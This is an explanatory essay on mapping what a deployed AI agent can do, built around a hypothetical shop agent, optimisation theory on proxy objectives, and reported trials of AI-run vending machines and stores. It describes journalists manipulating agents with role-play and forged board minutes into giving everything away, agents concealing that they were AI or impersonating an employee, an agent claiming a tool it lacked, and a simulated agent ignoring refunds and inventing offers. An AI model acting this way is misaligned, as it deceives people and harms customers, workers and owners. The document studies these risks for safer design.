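# Mapping everything a deployed AI agent can do before launch, including the actions nobody wants

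## What is an AI agent's action space?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited supervision. The same model that can draft a refund letter as a chatbot can look up the order, refund the money and email the customer when it runs as an agent. An agent's action space is the set of all actions it is technically able to take. This set is usually larger than its designers had in mind, because the tools and passwords they give the agent for one purpose also work for others. Mapping the action space before launch means finding those other uses while they are still easy to address.

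The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions as an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The difference matters little for mapping, because a system with a tool for changing prices can change them under either definition.

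### Tools, actions and credentials

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that sets a price or sends an email. The model at the centre of the agent only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the software around the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from tampered tool descriptions, defines a tool-using action as a pair (κ, i), where κ is the chosen tool and i is its input. Setting a price therefore counts as an action only when the input is specified, as in "set the price of product 17 to 4.99". The action also includes the state of the world at the moment of the call. Refunding 30.00 on an order is routine the first time, but an identical second call is a loss.

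Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop with 200 products and 40 customer groups, such as students, trade buyers and people in a particular country. The agent has four tools, which set the price of a product, open or close the shop to a customer group, issue a refund, and send a message. The designers expect it to change prices by a few per cent, keep the shop open to nearly everyone, refund damaged goods and answer questions. The shop's owner is the deployer, the party that connects the model to these tools and puts the agent into use.

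Most tools need a credential (a password, key or token) that another system uses to identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Google Drive tool, a browser tool together with the Google login, or a code-running tool together with access tokens. A designer who looks only for a tool with "Drive" in its name will miss the other two routes to the same files.

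A credential's effective permissions are everything it allows, regardless of why it was issued. Suppose the key used by the shop's price tool also allows its holder to delete products. With only the four tools above, the agent can't send a deletion request, so deletion is outside its action space. If the agent also gets a tool that runs code, and that code can read the key, deletion becomes part of its action space even though nobody wrote a deletion tool. Security engineers try to prevent this with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

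IMDA defines an agent's action space by the tools the agent may use and its permissions on those tools. It treats autonomy separately, as the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and links it to the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. This separation is useful because people often mistake an instruction for a limit. An instruction such as "Never sell below cost" may make below-cost prices rarer, but the agent can still set any of them with a valid call.

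### Planned, possible and undesired actions

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The same purchasing authority covers the supplies and the ticket, though the user wanted only the supplies.

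An agent's action space is the set of all its possible actions. The planned actions are those the designers had in mind when they built the agent. The undesired actions are the possible ones that the designers, or the people affected, would not want. Some planned actions are undesired, and not all unplanned ones are.

Some unplanned actions are welcome. If the shop agent tells customers about a late delivery before they complain, the owner may be delighted. A planned action can be unwelcome to someone it affects. For example, an owner may want the agent to bar a group of customers that returns many goods, but the honest customers in that group would object. Planned actions can also combine to produce a result nobody planned. A single 10% price cut is ordinary, but thirty in a row take a product from 20.00 to about 0.85. Stein notes that some actions in a large action space may be harmful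 individually, and others only in combination.

### Possible does not mean likely

Designers can't infer from the size of an action space how often an agent will take the worst actions in it. An agent with the shop's four tools might run for years without setting a price near zero. Stein separates an agent into a model, which determines its tendency to misbehave, and tools, which determine whether that tendency can become a harmful action.

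Data on what agents do in practice are consistent with this. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible (such as emailing a customer), and 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The data cover only one provider. Anthropic could not always tell simulated actions from real ones, and it could not see checks that its customers run downstream. Most importantly, the figures cover only the actions agents took, and the same agents may have had tools that allowed many more.

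IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Impact rises when the agent can modify data as well as read it, and when its changes are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems, which may carry hostile instructions.

A map of the shop agent's action space needs to show both what the agent can do and how likely it is to do it. Designers can find out whether the agent can set a price of 0.00 by reading the tool's code or trying the call on a test copy of the shop. Whether it will do so depends on the model, its instructions and what customers write to it. Designers have to estimate that likelihood, and it can change if the deployer swaps in a new model, even if the tools stay the same. Without likelihoods, the map would treat a price of zero the same as a price of 19.98 where 19.99 was better. The map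 should also include possible actions that never came up in testing, since an agent in charge of sales has set all its prices to zero.

### From a written list to tools and credentials

The term "action space" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. There, the designer specifies the set of actions the program can take. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven video games. At each step, the program chose from a numbered set of 4 to 18 legal actions, depending on the game. The network had one output for each valid action, so it could not produce an action outside the set. For Pong, the set has six actions, three of them redundant, according to *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari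 Games* (2019).

The standard software for this research requires this list. *PDDLGym* (2020) explains that Gym, a toolkit for building practice environments, requires each environment to declare its space of possible actions. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the successor toolkit, where the declaration defines the valid actions for the one function that moves the simulation forward. Designers still did not foresee every use of the moves, even with a complete list. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier game-playing programs that had learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games.

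Language models made it harder to list every action an agent can take. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, which they described as enlarging the action space from A to A ∪ L, where L is the unlimited space of language. The additions were "thoughts", which had no effect on the outside world. A designer still chose the actions in A, and for question-answering there were three: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search tool weaker than the best available, to force the model to reason its way to the right page. But because the search tool accepted free text, even these three kinds of action included more specific actions than anyone could list.

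A later survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), makes a similar division between text, which does not directly alter anything outside the agent, and actions, which call tools or change an environment. The shop agent's message tool does not fit neatly into either category, because its argument is text that goes to a customer who may act on it.

Usually nobody writes down the full set of actions a current agent can take. That set depends on which tools someone connected and the credentials behind them. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) contrast older programs, which follow predefined rules, with agents that can read documentation while running and work out how to use new tools. The broadest case is the computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. IMDA notes that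 it can take any action a person could take with the same equipment. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools that modify something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of the spread of general-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers. Stein could not observe whether anyone used the tools after downloading them.

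Designers do not cut an agent's action space to the minimum because its breadth is part of what makes the agent useful. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work and observes that the breadth of the action space largely determines which tasks an agent can take on. It also concludes that the field has built agents that can act before building agents with bounded authority.

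The idea that someone ought to set the bounds on purpose was already in the OpenAI white paper. Shavit and colleagues list seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable:

1. evaluating suitability for the task
2. constraining the action space and requiring approval
3. setting default behaviours
4. making the agent's activity legible
5. automatic monitoring
6. attributability, so that people can trace an action to a responsible party
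7. interruptibility and maintaining control

Under the second practice, they propose that users authorise certain actions in advance, such as large irreversible payments, and that deployers or developers block some actions entirely. They start from obvious actions, such as controlling weapons or moving large sums, and offer no procedure for finding the rest. They present all seven practices as a starting point and call them insufficient on their own.

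### Counting the shop agent's actions

The obvious method would be to list every action. The shop is a fair test of this method because it is small and its tools are narrow.

| Tool | What a call specifies | Distinct single calls |
|---|---|---|
| Set price | one of 200 products; a price from 0.00 to 999.99 | 20,000,000 |
| Open or close the shop | one of 40 customer groups; open or closed | 80 |
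| Issue refund | an order; an amount | grows with every order |
| Send message | a recipient; free text | no practical limit |

Prices from 0.00 to 999.99 in steps of 0.01 give 100,000 values, so 200 products have 20 million possible price calls. A person who checked one call per second, day and night, would need about 231 days to check each price separately. A complete price list assigns one of those values to each product, so there are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible lists.

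The number of calls a tool allows is a poor guide to what it can bring about. The access tool allows only 80, but each of the 40 customer groups can be admitted or shut out independently, so those calls can produce 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Checking one per second would take roughly 35,000 years. About 1.2 billion of the combinations shut out 30 or more groups, and exactly one admits nobody.

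A computer could quickly check the 20 million price calls, but only against a rule that someone had already written, such as "flag any price below cost". To write that rule, a designer must first have thought of below-cost prices as a kind of action. So designers have to list kinds of action and their limits: which arguments each tool accepts, over what range, in what state of the shop, and how often. The 20 million price calls then fit on one line, "set price: any product, 0.00 to 999.99, any number of times a day", which shows that a price can be set to zero. The access tool also needs a line about the resulting state, "any number of groups may be closed at once", because no single call shuts out most of the customers.

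## Why would an agent set prices to zero or turn most customers away?

An agent may set a price to zero because zero best meets the goal its owner gave it, because a customer persuaded it to, or because it made a mistake. Mathematical theory helps explain the first case. A program that tries hard to maximize a number often ends up at the limits of what it can do, and a single product from the shop can show why.

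### The best price under four goals

As a made-up example, suppose each unit of the product costs the shop 3, and customers buy 100 − 10p units a day at a price of p. Each increase of 1 in the price loses the shop ten sales a day, and at a price of 10 nobody buys.

If the owner asks for as many sales as possible, the agent sets the price p to 0, gives away 100 units a day and loses 300 a day. If the owner asks for revenue, the agent maximises p(100 − 10p), which peaks at p = 5. For profit, it maximises (p − 3)(100 − 10p), which peaks at p = 6.50, where 35 units each earn 3.50. If the owner asks for the highest profit on each unit sold, the agent sets the price to 9.90 and makes one sale a day.

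| What the agent maximises | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 0.00 | 100 | 0.00 | −300.00 |
| Revenue | 5.00 | 50 | 250.00 | 100.00 |
| Profit | 6.50 | 35 | 227.50 | 122.50 |
| Profit per unit sold | 9.90 | 1 | 9.90 | 6.90 |

A program's objective is the number it tries to maximise. Units sold is a linear objective, because each cut of 1 in the price adds ten sales. Cutting the price from 1 to 0 adds as many sales as cutting it from 6 to 5, so the agent has no reason to stop before the end of the range. Revenue and profit peak in the middle because each further price change brings a smaller gain, and eventually a loss.

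The same reasoning works with many variables. The possible price lists for 200 products form a box with 200 dimensions, and a linear objective over that box has an optimum at a corner, where every price is at one end of its range. This is true of any bounded region with flat sides, because a program can start inside, move in a direction that improves the objective until it meets a side, then move along the side until it reaches a corner. Other points can at best tie with the optimal corner. If demand for all 200 products falls in a straight line as prices rise, the number of units sold is highest at the corner where every product is free.

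### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The agent that maximises sales loses money because its objective doesn't include money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that optimises a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", he wrote, and people who care about one of those variables may find the solution highly undesirable.

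Russell was right to write "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is likely to hold when the system pushes some of the k variables to unusual values, but less clearly so when they only need to reach plausible ones. For example, an agent that must sell 40 units a day can charge 6 and change nothing else. For the claim to hold, the neglected variable must also affect the objective somehow. An agent that maximises sales has no reason to turn customers away, since that can only lose sales, but it may grant every refund request if easy refunds bring buyers back.

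Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the claim under stated assumptions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person cannot describe everything they want, so they give a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then optimises this proxy as far as possible.

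The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The price example has this structure. Its two attributes are units sold, q, and the margin on each unit, m = p − 3. Demand limits the two together, so q + 10m cannot exceed 70. If the proxy contains only q, the margin falls to the lowest value the price tool allows, which is −3 at a price of zero.

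Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad, because the minimum of an omitted attribute could be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any level of wellbeing, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person to that level or below it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of wellbeing, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

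One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but reward it only for the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes they could have rewarded. An owner who judged the shop agent by its first week might therefore see only the improvement.

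### How a higher average turns customers away

Average profit can be a more dangerous target than total profit. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers. Each year, 500 yield a profit of 200 each, 3,500 yield 30 each, and 6,000 yield 5 each. The owner asks the agent to raise the average profit per customer.

| Customers admitted | Number | Average profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 23.50 | 235,000 |
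| All but the 6,000 who yield 5 | 4,000 | 51.25 | 205,000 |
| Only the 500 who yield 200 | 500 | 200.00 | 100,000 |

Removing any customer who is below the average raises the average. After the agent drops the 6,000 least profitable customers, the average is 51.25. The 3,500 customers who each yield 30 were above the old average but are below the new one. Dropping them too raises the average to 200, but by then the agent has excluded 95% of the customers and cut total profit by 57%.

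If each of the shop's 40 customer groups contains 250 people with similar spending, the agent needs only 38 calls to its access tool to do this. Designers who considered each closure separately could easily approve the tool.

An average is a ratio, not a linear objective, but a ratio of two linear quantities also has an optimum at a corner. Total profit has its optimum at a corner too, which is to admit everyone, since every customer yields something. Corners are therefore not always harmful, and designers need to check what a particular corner would do to the shop and its customers.

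### Reaching the same extremes without maximising

Customers can talk an agent into an extreme action. A customer might claim that the owner promised a free replacement, and the agent might set the price to 0.00 so the order can go through. Journalists persuaded the agent running a newsroom vending machine to give its goods away. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that models trained on human ratings systematically agree with a user's false statements when disagreeing would lower the expected reward for being helpful. This tendency makes agents easier to persuade.

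An agent can also act sensibly on a false belief. If a product's cost field is blank, the agent may assume that the product costs nothing, or that it is old stock to be sold at any price. If it misreads a customer group's label as a fraud warning, it may turn away honest customers. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work, covering three models and ten scenarios, and found that agents repeatedly failed because they made plausible but wrong assumptions about data values.

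The same study found cases where a model reasoned correctly and then produced the wrong output. The shop agent might have the right goal, work out that 6.50 is the best price, and then misplace the decimal point and send 0.65 to the price tool. At that price, the demand formula gives 93.5 units a day and a loss of about 220. If it sent 65.00 instead, nobody would buy the product.

### Are language-model agents really maximisers?

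The corner argument assumes a program that searches for the best value of an objective, and a language model may not do this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Developers have to train them to act as optimisers, and the training may not fully succeed.

Hägele and colleagues tested how models fail by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias (repeating the same mistake) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). A shop agent that always set a price of zero would show bias, while one that chose 0, 65, 6.50 and 12 on different attempts would show high variance. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.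 Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Other studies suggest that language models are often poor at optimising. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long interactive tasks, and in 38 of them the agent had settled too early on a suboptimal strategy. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which three language models searched directly for the best values of continuous variables. The models did not match established search algorithms, and 22 of the 180 runs stopped making progress. A shop agent with these weaknesses might try a few prices around 6 and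 never test zero.

Poor optimisers can still end up at extremes. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple tasks of 100 steps. In one task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stores. Each extra unit was worth less as a store grew, and the task penalised imbalance, so the best strategy was to keep the stores roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but by step 11 it was putting all ten units into one store. That store finished at 1,076 and the other at 154. An explicit hint to balance the stores improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

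In another task, GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels close to a target of 100. It managed for a few steps, then began adding more and more to one of them, and by step 99 that level was 10,984 above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. If so, a shop agent that had cut a price several times might keep cutting it. The evidence is limited, because both models are small and now old, and the study ran each task only ten times per model and reports no failure rates. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to control.

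These two studies are hard to reconcile, since Hägele and colleagues found growing inconsistency and Pihlakas and Kuriakose found structured drift. Neither tested an agent that runs a shop, and such an agent might not have to do the maximising itself. If it can run code, it can write a short program that finds the price with the most sales. An owner who tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps whichever sells the most is also doing part of the maximising.

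More importantly, the objection doesn't apply when the cause is persuasion, a false belief or a misplaced decimal point. A price of 0.00 loses the shop 300 a day whatever led the agent to set it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar point in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the essay that prompted Russell's remark. Lanier dismissed fears of an AI takeover. He imagined cheap drones that kill people and argued that the problem was the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. He thought it made little difference whether teenagers, an AI or a random process controlled it. The shop agent's actuators are its price and access tools, and designers can examine what those tools allow without first deciding whether the model is a maximiser.

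The cause still affects how often the action happens and how far it spreads. A misplaced decimal point probably affects one product, and the agent may well get the price right on a second attempt. Hägele and colleagues observe that trying again often fixes inconsistent failures. An agent that maximises sales would set the price to zero again and do the same for the other 199 products.

### Would a better objective make limits unnecessary?

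Changing the agent's objective from units sold to profit raises the price from 0 to 6.50 and turns a loss of 300 into a profit of 122.50, with no change to the tools. If the designers could write down everything that mattered, and the agent pursued it correctly, limiting its actions would add little.

They are unlikely to manage this, and small errors can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective whose only error is a small reward for an intermediate step towards a much more valuable goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything like that again, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step forever. A shop agent given a small reward for each customer enquiry could similarly keep people talking instead of selling them anything.

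*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a more general result, that any error in the objective, however small, leaves room for a proxy with catastrophic results. But the proof uses a rather unnatural proxy, and according to the paper, most natural ones would probably do well if they had to track human values closely. The result therefore means that a nearly correct objective isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it doesn't show that a carefully chosen one will usually fail.

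An agent can take an extreme action even when it measures profit accurately. Suppose the cost of serving each of the 10,000 customers rises by 6. The 6,000 customers who used to bring in a profit of 5 each now lose the shop 1 each, so an agent that maximises total profit would turn them all away. That would raise profit from 175,000 to 181,000, or about 3%, but 60% of customers would lose access. The owner might consider this a poor trade, and the excluded customers probably would too.

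Designers could add a penalty for unwanted actions to the objective, but the agent can then accept the penalty whenever other gains outweigh it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* calls this boundary trading. Suppose the agent scores one point per unit sold and loses 20 points if the price is below cost. At a price of 3 it scores 70, and at zero it scores 100 − 20 = 80, so it still gives the product away. A penalty of 40 would prevent this until demand grew by more than a third. If the price tool refuses anything below 3, the agent can't make this trade at any level of demand. The objective is still flawed, though, so the agent would charge exactly 3, sell 70 units and make no profit, which is better than losing 300 but well short of 122.50.

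The theory also supports combining limits on what the robot may change with regular updates to its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when nobody knows all the omitted attributes. They also show that if the person regularly updates the objective to reward the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot doesn't waste resources, each small step can be an improvement. Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state in their model.

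Regular updates work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the shop agent can reprice all 200 products within minutes and the owner checks the results once a day, a bad objective can cause damage for most of a day before anyone can correct it.

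## What have agents and pricing software done when put in charge of sales?

Agents running real shops have sold goods below cost, given them away and set every price to zero. In simulations, newer agents have ignored refund requests and agreed on prices with competitors. Most of the evidence comes from small trials by Anthropic and by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

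### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. Its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

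Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack (a workplace chat service) and change prices at the checkout. Its email tool could not send real emails and connected it only to Andon Labs. The staff there restocked the fridge for a fee and posed as the wholesalers.

The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Customers also talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would stop offering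 discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. Claudius doesn't seem to have been pushing a number to its limit, as in the corner argument.

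Claudius also made mistakes in what it told customers. For a time, it told them to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In the online shop, both would be calls to the message tool, so a limit on prices or refunds would not catch them.

### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

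One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40.

During the same promotion, the agent offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these, corrected the agent's arithmetic when it got the total wrong, and received $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let him use the credit to pay the $1,000. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled happy-hour orders.

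A customer had earlier asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message. Andon Labs observes that the agent seemed to prioritize raising these scores far above profit, so the customer may in effect have given it a new objective. A rule against selling any product below cost would have blocked the truck but not the store credit, which is not a product and has no cost price.

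Human review stopped at least one action. A customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A reviewer rejected the email before it was sent.

The Andon Labs report also suggests that designers shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it can do. An agent running on GPT-5 told staff that it used an internal script to fill shopping carts on Amazon, but it had no such tool. When staff pressed it, it gave the script's name and a list of inputs.

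### New models, a supervisor and required price checks

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a healthier business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius gained customer records, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, a browser for comparing prices, and payment links that let it collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers, so it needed a human for every purchase. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to sites in New York and London.

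Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. The overall effect on generosity is unclear because Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved, and a refund gives up the whole price while most discounts give up only part of it. Designers who restrict one way of giving money away should also watch the others.

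Anthropic's AI store went from heavy losses in April and May 2025 to steady profits from October, according to the company's chart of weekly results, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. Quoted prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. Anthropic also credits the tools themselves, better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. It says the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager, Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

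This ranking is a judgement by the people who ran the trial. They changed the models, tools and prompts in overlapping steps and did not test each change alone. Their colleagues were also growing tired of haggling, which would have helped the shop whatever Anthropic changed. The required price check was itself a prompt, so Claudius could still quote too low a price. The Decoder notes that shop-branded hats sold at a loss of about 50% each.

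Employees also led the agents into actions that a list of prices would not have included. One engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Cash and Claudius were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Neither case required a special tool, because an agent can make an offer that somebody might accept just by sending a message.

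### Seventy journalists and a free PlayStation

In late 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try a vending machine for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after it, describes the trial in an account republished by To Vima. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touchscreen, and customers paid on trust. Stern loaded the goods and logged them by hand because the agent had no sensors to detect what was inside.

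The first version of the agent, Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed the rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but not after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, sent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

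The agent also agreed to order wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5 during this period. Journalists had persuaded it to buy the PlayStation for "marketing purposes". Claudius gave everything away after it arrived. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic replaced the agent with a version running on Sonnet 4.5, supervised by Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, which eventually accepted this, and everything became free again.

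The agent made everything free on both occasions, so no effective minimum price can have been in place. The supervisor was a poor substitute for one. It could refuse a discount request, but it had no reliable way to distinguish a real board decision from a forged one, and the forgery reached it through the agent it was meant to supervise.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers its customers. He also thought earlier models would have done far worse.

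The journalists were trying to break the agent, and so were many customers in the other offices. Andon Labs reports that people at each site usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. None of these accounts compares the number of successful attempts with the number that failed. They show that an agent can end up setting every price to zero, but an owner can't use them to estimate how often that would happen in a shop with ordinary customers.

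### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Labs gave an agent far wider powers in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling snacks, candles and books. Observer reports that Luna, the agent in charge, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received $100,000, a corporate credit card and premises with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna hired contractors to fit out the shop and recruited two full-time workers through job sites. Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay.

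Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says Luna has set prices and handled logistics well. The shop was still losing money when he spoke to Observer. Luna estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of at least $6,300. Rent makes up more than half of the costs, and Andon Labs signed the lease, so the loss is weak evidence about Luna's pricing.

The more troubling actions involved misleading people. In some phone interviews, Luna chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI, and told Andon Labs that saying so first would "likely deter good applicants". Mona, an agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, impersonated an employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to prioritise a human.

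In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Many human managers would also have dismissed the worker. But Luna could equally forget a policy on discounts, so a limit that exists only in an agent's notes is weak.

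### Price agreements and unpaid refunds in simulations

Because simulations can be repeated, researchers can count how often an agent does something. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

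Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs. GPT-6 Astra has since reached $15,514.70. Another version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents at the same location, where they compete for customers and can trade with each other.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) summarises what Andon Labs reported about six runs of Arena, a competition between agents. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty. It also invented competing offers when it negotiated with suppliers, and broke 11 truces with rival agents. Agents could report misconduct to a simulated management, but every report led only to the same automatic reply. The article attaches an average of $11,182 to the competition, but Andon Labs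 lists that figure for the version with a single agent.

The table combines these figures with the final balances that TechFeed gives for the Arena round of 24 July 2026.

| Model | Final balance in the July round | Refunds paid over six runs | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $655 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $8.54 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | not reported | 1 |

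Russell's point about neglected variables fits this case better than it fits the office fridge. The score counted the bank balance but not how the agent treated its customers, and refunds fell almost to zero. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same incentive, paid about $109 in refunds per run and still won, so the incentive doesn't fully explain what Opus 5 did.

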